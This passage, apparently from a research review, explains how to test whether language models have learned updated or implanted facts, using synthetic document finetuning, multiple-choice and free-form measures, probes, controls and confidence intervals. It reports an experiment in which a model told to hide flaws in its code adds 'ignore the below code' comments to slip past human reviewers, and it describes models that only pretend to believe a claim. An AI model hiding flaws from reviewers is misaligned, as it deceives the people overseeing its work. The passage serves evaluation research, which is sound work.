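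A model that answers correctly after thinking may have inferred the fact rather than recalled it. Suppose a model has never read that H&M left Russia but has learned that many Western retailers did so after the invasion of Ukraine. Given time to think, it could infer H&M's exit. Calderon and colleagues found few cases of inference without encoding, between 0.1% and 3.2% of facts depending on the model, but they had selected facts that are hard to guess. Real updates often follow a trend and are easier to infer. To estimate how often this happens, a researcher could let the model think about the same questions before training it on the articles. This estimate might miss cases where the trained model infers the new fact from other details it remembers from the articles.

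## Can a model pass these tests without believing or using the fact?

A model can parrot a new fact, repeating it correctly when asked but not applying it elsewhere. This happened with Li and Goyal's trained models on the indirect questions.

Much of the research on this difference comes from people who implant false claims in models. They may want to replace a model's dangerous knowledge with harmless errors, or to set traps that expose a model trying to deceive its users. A model that only repeats the claim is of little use for either purpose, so their tests go beyond direct questions. The same tests can be used for real updates by substituting the new fact for the implanted claim and the old fact for the true one.

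### Four measures for an implanted claim

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, implanted twelve false claims, mainly in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each claim, they had one description of a world in which it is true and another that gives the real facts. The training documents came from the false description and the test questions from the pair. The four measures are:

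| Measure | What the model sees | Closest test of an update |
|---|---|---|
| MCQ Knowledge | A question with four options, one of which matches the implanted claim | New versus distractors |
| MCQ Distinguish | A question whose options include both the implanted claim and the true version | New versus old |
| Open-Ended Belief | A question without options; an LLM judge decides which version the answer fits | Free-form |
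| Generative Distinguish | Both full descriptions, with an instruction to reason about which is more likely to be true | None |

The match with the earlier designs is close but not exact. Wang and colleagues say only that the true version may be missing from an MCQ Knowledge question, so some of these questions may include it. Slocum and colleagues reuse MCQ Distinguish but offer only two options, so guessing gives 50% instead of 25%.

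Generative Distinguish is the strictest of the four tests. Its prompt includes the information that one of two accounts is wrong and lets the model reason before answering, whereas an ordinary question does not hint that anything is in doubt.

### Results depend on how plausible the claim is

Wang and colleagues sorted their claims into three classes, with four claims in each.

| Class | Implanted claim | True version |
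|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Donald Trump announced a $5 billion AI project called Gateway | He announced the $500 billion Stargate project |
| Event before they end | Twelve nations are bidding to host the 2034 football World Cup | Saudi Arabia was the only bidder |
| Egregiously false | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | It follows an inverse square law |

In all three classes, the trained models picked the implanted claim more often than the untrained ones did, and their open answers mostly agreed with it. But on Generative Distinguish, scores fell steadily from the most plausible class to the least.

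On events after its training data ended, the untrained model sometimes scored high on MCQ Distinguish because the researchers had chosen surprising real events, which made the false versions look more likely. The model also had no old fact to overcome for these events, so the claims are closer to additions than to updates. On open questions about events, the untrained model refused about 50% of the time and the trained one about 20%. Wang and colleagues left out the refusals, so the two models' scores cover different sets of answers.

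Different measures can also give conflicting results for a single claim. After training on documents about the inverse cube law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem. But when it had to choose between the true and false descriptions of gravity, it recognised that the inverse cube law was false. Slocum and colleagues found the same inconsistency in a Llama model, which applied the cube law in physics problems but identified it as false when they asked it to criticise a text containing it.

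In another experiment, Wang and colleagues showed more clearly that a model can act on a claim it would call false. They implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code", then instructed the model to hide flaws in the code it wrote. The model scored near 0 on Generative Distinguish, so it rejected the claim on reflection, yet it sometimes added such comments to its code. Stating the claim in the prompt produced the same behaviour without any training.

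### A model that only pretends

Wang and colleagues also tried an alternative that takes less compute than training. They put the false description into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. This worked at least as well as training for plausible claims but much worse for egregious ones.

A replication on the Alignment Forum, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* (2025), treats this result as a warning about the measures. Its author trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 10,000 synthetic documents claiming that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content, which actually helps preserve it. Each measure had 50 questions. The untrained model scored 0% on almost all of the measures, and the trained model scored between 48% and 78%.

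The author then left the model untrained and changed only the prompt:

1. The claim alone in the system prompt did well on MCQ Knowledge and poorly on the other measures.
2. Ten worked examples of answering in line with common misconceptions, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, helped mainly with open questions.
3. Ten examples built on absurd statements, such as that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior, beat the trained model on all four measures.
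4. An instruction to pretend that the "false fact" was true, and to answer every question accordingly, scored 100% on all four.

The last prompt labels the claim false, and the model's weights are unchanged. The model has learned nothing about honey, yet it gets full marks on every measure. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned a claim or is only answering as if it were true. The absurd examples probably worked because they made it obvious that the task was to answer that way.

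The author also sets out a good reply to this. Pregnancy tests are reliable even though someone could fool one by adding hormones to the sample, and a belief test can likewise be reliable as long as nobody tells the model to pretend. The author accepts this reasoning for measuring what an ordinary model believes. But if researchers use the scores to develop a training method, they may end up choosing one that works by teaching the model to play a role.

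The objection that a model may only be pretending to believe a fact is weaker when the model learned the fact in training. A model trained on news articles about H&M has no instruction to pretend that the company left Russia. The objection matters more when the new fact is in the prompt, as in document lookup or a fact-in-prompt control, because a right answer may mean only that the model followed the prompt.

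Training could teach a model to play a role without anyone intending it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by training a model on chats in which the system prompt gave the false description and told the model to pretend. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer answered in line with the claim. Training on ordinary synthetic documents changes the model's answers without any prompt, so it seems to work differently. Adding a notice to the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, weakened this effect only for egregious claims.

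The replication also included questions where acting on a false claim would conflict with the model's aim of avoiding harm, but the results were inconclusive.

### Tasks, consequences and estimates

Slocum and colleagues designed their tests to look for more than a repeated claim. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, adding a fourth class of subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. They compared three methods:

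- **Prompting:** Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.
- **Knowledge editing:** They broke each description into single-sentence facts and inserted these with AlphaEdit.
- **Synthetic document finetuning:** They used the mix of documents and web pages described earlier.

Three of their tests don't mention the claim. If the claim is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model may have to write code for a smart oven (a downstream task), describe safety rules for a commercial bakery (an indirect consequence) or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. An LLM judge decides whether each response fits the claim or the truth better, and skips unclear ones. The application questions of O'Neill and colleagues have a similar purpose but stay closer to the wording of the claim.

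Prompting and synthetic documents both passed these tests for most claims, although egregious claims did worse in the downstream tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It often implanted one piece of a story without the rest, probably because editing sentence by sentence makes it hard to link the pieces.

Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 training documents and changed only how many different prompts had produced them, down to a set that just paraphrased one description. More variety greatly improved scores on tasks, consequences and estimates, but scores on direct questions stayed about the same. A developer who asked only direct questions would have no reason to prefer the varied documents.

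In these tests, a judge could also credit a model with using a claim that seems not to have affected its numerical answer. One implanted claim is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios, and one question asks for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. In the published examples, the model trained on documents estimates about $66 million. The prompted model estimates about $23 million, as does the model edited with AlphaEdit, which ignores the claim. The prompted model does mention the claim as a source of demand for such programmes, so a judge could count that as using it.

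A model may also mention a claim because training has made it bring up the subject even where it is irrelevant. For example, a model trained on a false account of how an ALS drug won approval names the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing web pages into the training data and starting each training document with a fixed tag, but their final models still raised the subject somewhat more often than the model without this training. Mentioning a claim is therefore good evidence that the model uses it only if the model also leaves it out where it doesn't belong.

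Other work suggests that the effects of training can weaken on questions further from the training text. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* asks whether training a model on the discovery of a new planet also makes it expect new astronomy textbooks. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026), models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions further from the training topics, though the training still affected their results on a separate test of gender bias.

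### Arguing with the model

Slocum and colleagues also told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the error in a text that agreed with the claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim over four turns.

Prompted models often gave up the claim under this pressure. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, except when the claim was egregious. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, reports that their belief rate for egregious claims was below 40% under adversarial conditions.

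These challenges may also help to expose pretending. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a model told to pretend scored well on direct questions, but poorly once they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. In the honey replication, however, the pretending model still scored almost 100% after a similar warning. Both experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, so the difference must come from the claims or the wording. A model told both "pretend this is true" and "say what you really believe" has conflicting instructions, and its answer may mainly show which one it followed.

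A debate is an easy test if the opponent argues weakly. For example, one false claim is that Kansas voters passed an amendment in 2022 that removed abortion protections from the state constitution. They actually rejected it. In the trained model's printed debate, the opponent asks how such a narrow victory could have had such immediate legal effects but never says that the amendment failed, so the model can keep defending the claim without much difficulty.

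Written evidence had a stronger effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned the true description, models trained on the false claim became much less likely to repeat it. But when the search returned the false description, the model that had not been trained on the claim similarly shifted toward it, despite having learned the true one. As in Gu and colleagues' experiment with added passages, the scores partly measure how much a model relies on its prompt.

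More thinking made little difference. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on six false claims and pushed it to reason for up to 1,200 tokens about whether its knowledge was reliable. It changed sides while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. When it did, it tended to move towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the false version on more plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training may not teach models to question what they hold firmly, in which case later models might do better.

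### Probing the model's internal state

A model could give the implanted answer while representing it internally as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the model's internal state for 200 true and false statements about ordinary things, such as whether an airline is a company. They then applied the probe to the implanted claims, and counted a claim as successfully implanted if the probe labelled it true and the real version false.

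According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the probe labeled plausible claims implanted with documents as true more than 95% of the time. But most claims also passed when they were only stated in the prompt, so this probe has the same weakness as the four measures. It can label a claim as true when the model has only read it in its instructions.

A stricter probe tried to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths:

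1. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted.
2. They trained the probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects.
3. They tested it on the remaining subject, and repeated this for each one.

The test needs to include true implanted claims, because otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting which statements came from synthetic documents. The probe identified most of the false claims, but it failed on all the events after the training data ended and on three of the five events before then. For those claims, the researchers found no simple internal mark of falsehood.

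Five claims are too few to put much weight on the fraction. Separating two groups also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves one of them. The synthetic documents use words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe partly relied on whether a statement seemed normal or unusual, so it may have picked up the tone of the documents rather than the model's view of the claim.

### What these tests add and what they cost

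For an updated fact, each kind of test would look for something that the three usual formats can miss. These are made-up examples for H&M's exit from Russia:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Downstream task | "Plan an afternoon of budget clothes shopping in Moscow." |
| Indirect consequence | "Which foreign fashion chains do Russian clothing brands still compete with?" |
| Estimate | "Roughly how many people do Swedish clothing chains employ in Russia?" |
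| Challenge | "My friend bought a coat at H&M in Moscow last week. Are you sure?" |

Resistance to challenge should be judged differently for real updates than for false claims. Someone who implants a falsehood wants the model to resist every argument. After a real update, a good model would keep the new fact when a user just insists on the old one. But it would change its answer if it saw reliable evidence that the shops had reopened, since a model that never changes its answer would also miss the next update.

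Training to this depth takes a lot of text. The 40,000 documents for one claim contain about 20 million tokens, roughly 6,000 times more than the 3,300 or so tokens of invented news the Playground has for each update. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models usually began to favor a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The Playground's models may therefore have done badly on indirect questions partly because they were trained on so little text about each event.

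Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 nano, so a benchmark of 1,000 updates would cost $16,000 to $80,000 before any training. Plausible claims need fewer different documents than egregious ones. For one egregious claim, training for the same number of steps on 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 cut the score on open questions from 80% to 50%.

These tests also take more resources to run than multiple choice. Long answers and debates need an LLM judge, and often a second model to argue. Probes need access to the model's internal state, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models. The stricter probe also needs a separate model with dozens of implanted claims.

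A researcher can estimate in advance which claims will be hard to implant. Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false option before training. This predicted the results of training fairly well, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures (*r*² near 0.6). Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked less well. Without such a measure, one training method can look better than another only because its claims were easier to implant.

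### Is any of this belief?

Wang and colleagues loosely define belief as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts", and say it is uncertain whether language models have beliefs in a meaningful sense. The honey replication similarly describes models as having "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs that anyone could check.

The behavioural definition doesn't clearly settle whether the model believes the cube law when it uses the law in physics problems but rejects it on reflection. We could say that it believes the cube law weakly, or that it believes the true law but has learned a habit that interferes with using it. The two descriptions predict the same answers on the tests so far and differ mainly in what they predict for new situations.

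Slocum and colleagues take a wider view, in which a belief should carry over to related subjects, survive scrutiny and be represented inside the model like other knowledge. They draw on philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them reliably predicts its behaviour. But their results show that a claim can have some of these properties without the others. Prompted claims carried over to related tasks but collapsed under challenge, while some claims implanted with documents survived a challenge but could still be distinguished from genuine knowledge by the stricter probe.

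Wang and colleagues propose a harder standard, under which the model should be unable to tell its implanted beliefs from its true ones even after further training. One could implant 100 false claims, train the model to pick out 50 of them, and test whether it can then pick out the other 50. If it can, the weights still distinguish the claims as false, or at least as different. This standard is useful to researchers who need a capable model not to see through an implanted falsehood. It is too strict for a true update, because a model could remember that it learned of H&M's exit later than most of what it knows about the company and still be right to believe it.

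## Which controls and how many questions does a sound comparison need?

A score from any of these tests is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a trained model picks the new fact on 45% of the questions. To judge whether the training worked, a developer also needs to know what the model scored before training, what score was possible, whether the model got worse at anything else, and how much the score might change with different questions.

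### Five controls

| Control | What the researcher does | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | Asks the same questions before training | The model already knew or could guess the answers |
| Fact in prompt | Adds the new fact to the untrained model's prompt | The questions are faulty or too hard for the model |
| Document lookup | Lets a search system add passages to the prompt | Training looks useful only because nobody tried a simpler method |
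| Unrelated facts | Asks about things that did not change, before and after training | The update spread to facts it should have left alone |
| General ability test | Gives the model MMLU or similar questions, before and after training | The training damaged the model |

The baseline needs the same prompt as the trained model. Trained Llama scored 60.7% on Li and Goyal's new-versus-distractors test using a chain of thought. Untrained Llama scored 21.9% with a chain of thought and 14.2% without one, so using the lower score as the baseline would inflate the gain from 38.8 to 46.5 points.

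The fact-in-prompt control shows how high a score can reasonably go. In O'Neill and colleagues' test, the original model scored 4% without the fact in its prompt and 91% with it, so a trained model that scored 60% would have made (60 − 4) / (91 − 4) = 64% of the possible gain.

*AusClinBench* (2026) uses the same pair of conditions for questions about current Australian clinical policy. In 168 of 3,042 pairs of model and question (5.5%), the model was wrong both without the relevant rule and with it. On one question, none of 28 models answered correctly without the rule, and only 2 of 27 did with it. When almost every model fails even when given the rule, the question or its answer key may be at fault. But some of these failures are the models' own errors. On another question, all 13 wrong answers overlooked an exception stated in the rule.

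Document lookup adds a search step, so it shows what a developer could achieve without training the model. In the Playground, it beat every trained model on both multiple-choice tests.

For unrelated facts, researchers usually check an edited model's answers against a dataset's reference answers. Since a model may disagree with many of these answers even before editing, Liu and colleagues propose comparing it with its earlier self. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions for the next word *w* after a question:

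*D* = Σ *P*before(*w*) log(*P*before(*w*) / *P*after(*w*)).

A measure of how much the model's predictions have changed is zero if they have stayed the same. After continued pretraining on a large news archive, however, some change is intended, so a researcher should also count how many previously correct answers have become wrong. Some of the questions should be about facts closely related to the update, because a model that has learned of H&M's exit from Russia might start to deny that H&M has shops in Poland.

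The general ability test should cover more than knowledge, because training can also damage a model's mathematical ability, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B. O'Neill and colleagues used 40 mathematics questions, 40 from MMLU and 20 on following a required format. They also gave the model a prompt containing twenty invented facts it had never trained on. After twenty rounds of training on other facts, its accuracy on questions that apply or combine the facts in the prompt had fallen from 83.3% to 73.9%. The fact-in-prompt control therefore needs repeating after training, because a ceiling measured beforehand will be too high.

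### How far could a score move?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. Llama's 45.1% on 1,000 new-versus-old questions therefore carries a margin of about 3 points either way. A score of 50% on 50 questions carries about 14 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

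The formula breaks down for small tests with very low or high scores. For one right answer out of 60, the number of indirect questions in the Playground, it gives an interval from −1.6% to 4.9%. For no right answers, it gives no margin at all. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, intervals of this kind that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which with *z* = 1.96 is

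(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

One right answer out of 60 then gives 0.3% to 8.9%, and none gives 0% to 6.0%.

The right margin also depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all questions like them. A company that wants its model to know 200 changes in its own catalogue may care only about those 200, in which case the main uncertainty is whether the model would answer the same way again. A researcher who recommends a training method for updates in general also has to account for which updates were tested.

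### Several questions about one fact

The Playground's 4,200 free-form questions cover only 1,000 updates, an average of 4.2 each. A model that missed an update altogether will probably fail most of its questions, so the fourth question adds less information than the first. If each fact has *m* questions and the results for one fact have a correlation of ρ, then *n* questions are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

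independent ones. Assuming a correlation of 0.5, the 4,200 questions are worth 4,200 / 2.6, or about 1,600. The margin around a score of 50% grows from 1.5 to 2.4 points. Under the same assumption, no number of extra questions about these 1,000 updates could be worth more than 2,000 independent ones, so it is usually better to add updates.

The actual correlation has to be estimated from the results. When Miller accounted for questions sharing a passage, the standard error tripled on the reading test DROP but grew by only about 10% on another, RACE-H.

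A simple way to allow for the grouping is to resample by fact:

1. Draw 1,000 facts at random from the 1,000 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the questions and answers that belong to each drawn fact, and compute the score.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval.

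O'Neill and colleagues resampled in this way in the experiment with 24 original facts and ten later ones. Training on varied examples of the later facts instead of repeated statements raised accuracy on the original facts by 37.6 points (interval 28.9 to 46.3). Varying the examples for the original facts changed accuracy by −2.4 points (interval −9.2 to 4.1). Twenty-four facts were enough to establish the large effect of varying the later facts' examples, but not to rule out a small effect of varying the original facts' examples. Resampling may understate the uncertainty with so few facts, since Bowyer and colleagues found its intervals too narrow on small tests.

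### Comparing tests fact by fact

Llama passed 60.7% of the new-versus-distractors questions and 45.1% of the new-versus-old questions. Based on these totals alone, the share of facts on which it passed both tests could be anywhere from 5.8% (60.7 + 45.1 − 100) to 45.1%. At the upper end, it would have passed only the easier test on another 15.6% of the facts. Finding the actual overlap requires the results for each fact.

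*ClinEdge* (2026), a medical benchmark, shows that two question formats can produce similar pass totals but often different verdicts on the same case. Seven models faced six patient cases, once as multiple choice and once in free form. They passed 8 of the 42 multiple-choice judgments and 12 of the 42 free-form ones. But 16 verdicts changed with the format: ten were passes only in free form and six only in multiple choice. Models passed both versions of a case only twice. The paper's interval for the share of changed verdicts, 25% to 53%, matches what 42 independent judgments would give. Six of the changes came from a single case, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

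No fixed adjustment converts multiple-choice scores into free-form scores, because the gap varies by model. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) paired 850 news questions in the two formats. Scores dropped from multiple choice to free form by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-4o-mini.

The table below uses invented data to sort 200 updates by which tests two models pass. The free-form question asks for the new fact without stating it.

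| New versus distractors | New versus old | Free-form | Model A | Model B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 50 | 74 | It has learned the new fact and prefers it |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | 30 | 12 | It recognises the new fact but cannot recall it |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | 20 | 0 | It can recall the new fact but chooses the old one when it sees both |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | 40 | 54 | It has learned the fact weakly or eliminated the distractors |
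| Fail | Pass | Fail | 6 | 0 | It guessed, or the order of the options affected its choice |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | 4 | 0 | A distractor is too plausible, or the judge is too lenient |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | 50 | 60 | It never stored the fact or cannot retrieve it |

Both models score 70%, 43% and 37% on the three tests, but Model B passes all three on 37% of the updates and Model A on only 25%. On 20 updates, Model A gives the old fact only when it is among the options, which Model B never does.

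Guessing can produce some of these patterns. A model that picks at random will pass both multiple-choice tests on one update in sixteen, or about 12 of the 200. Asking each question with the options in four different orders, and requiring the model to choose the new fact in at least three of them, cuts the chance of passing a test by guessing from 25% to about 5%.

### Comparing two training methods

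A comparison should also use the same questions for both methods, so that hard questions count equally against each. On the new-versus-old test, training on rephrased articles scored 5.9 points higher than memory conditioned training for Mistral. The margin of error on that difference would be about 4.2 points if the two sets of answers were unrelated, and about 3.0 if their results had a correlation of 0.5. Neither margin includes what might change if Li and Goyal trained the models again with the documents in another order.

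For right-or-wrong results, McNemar's test uses only the updates that one method passes and the other fails. Suppose one method passes 86 of 200 updates and the other passes 100. If only the first method passes 14 of them and only the second passes 28, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. If those counts are 44 and 58, the gap is still 7 percentage points, but chance would produce one at least as large about 20% of the time. The published averages would be the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to run the test.

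The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely one of them is to look impressive by chance. Three training methods, two models and two tests give twelve comparisons. Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first failure. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied it to published MMLU scores for nine models. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after the correction.

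### A plan for 200 updates

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two methods better teaches a model 200 updates. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises deciding what to measure before running anything and recording every later change to the procedure. Here the main measure could be the share of free-form answers that give the new fact when the question is about the present. The other results would help explain differences in that share.

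| Questions for each update | Prompt | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| One free-form question about the new fact that does not reveal the change | Question and a date after the update | 10 |
| Two free-form questions about details of the event | Same | 20 |
| One indirect question that does not name the entity | Same | 10 |
| New versus distractors | Same, with the options in four orders | 4 |
| New versus old | Four orders, each with a date before the update and a date after it | 8 |

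The work would go in this order:

1. Try out the prompts and the grading instructions on 20 spare updates. This includes the template that marks who is speaking in a chat, since a faulty one cost about 5 points in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026).
2. Put all the questions to the untrained model, with and without the new fact in its prompt. Replace questions that it answers correctly without the fact or gets wrong with it. Then collect fresh baseline answers, because some of the questions that survive will have done so by luck.
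3. Test the untrained model on document lookup, unrelated facts and general ability.
4. Train three copies of the model with each method, changing the order of the documents each time.
5. Ask every copy the free-form questions, then the multiple-choice ones, each in a new conversation. In a shared conversation, the model could copy the new fact from an earlier list of options.
6. Repeat the fact-in-prompt, unrelated-fact and ability tests on every copy.
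7. Have people grade a random sample of free-form answers from each method without knowing which method produced them, and compare their grades with the judge's.

Each copy gives 52 answers per update, or 10,400 in all, and the fact-in-prompt control doubles that to 20,800. The untrained model and six trained copies together give about 146,000 answers, most of them short.

With only 200 updates, collecting ten answers to each free-form question helps the developer detect smaller differences. In Miller's example with 198 questions, a comparison with one answer per question has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of 7.5 points. The developer should average the ten answers to each question before computing a margin of error, since they are not independent questions. In Miller's example, detecting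 a 3-point difference takes about 1,000 questions even without any randomness in the answers. If a 3-point difference would decide the choice of method, the developer needs more updates.

The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row per answer, giving the update, question, prompt, model copy, order of options, full reply and grade. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, argue that many benchmark faults are invisible without results for each question. One warning sign is a question that models tend to get right when they do badly on the rest. Each update and question also needs its own permanent label. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* reports 1,464 cases in which position-based labels gave different items the same label without an error message.

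The same release should include the prompts, the judge's instructions, the human grades, and a list of replaced questions with the reason for each replacement. Publishing every question would let later models train on the answers, so the developer could release the questions for 150 of the updates and keep the other 50 private for testing newer models.
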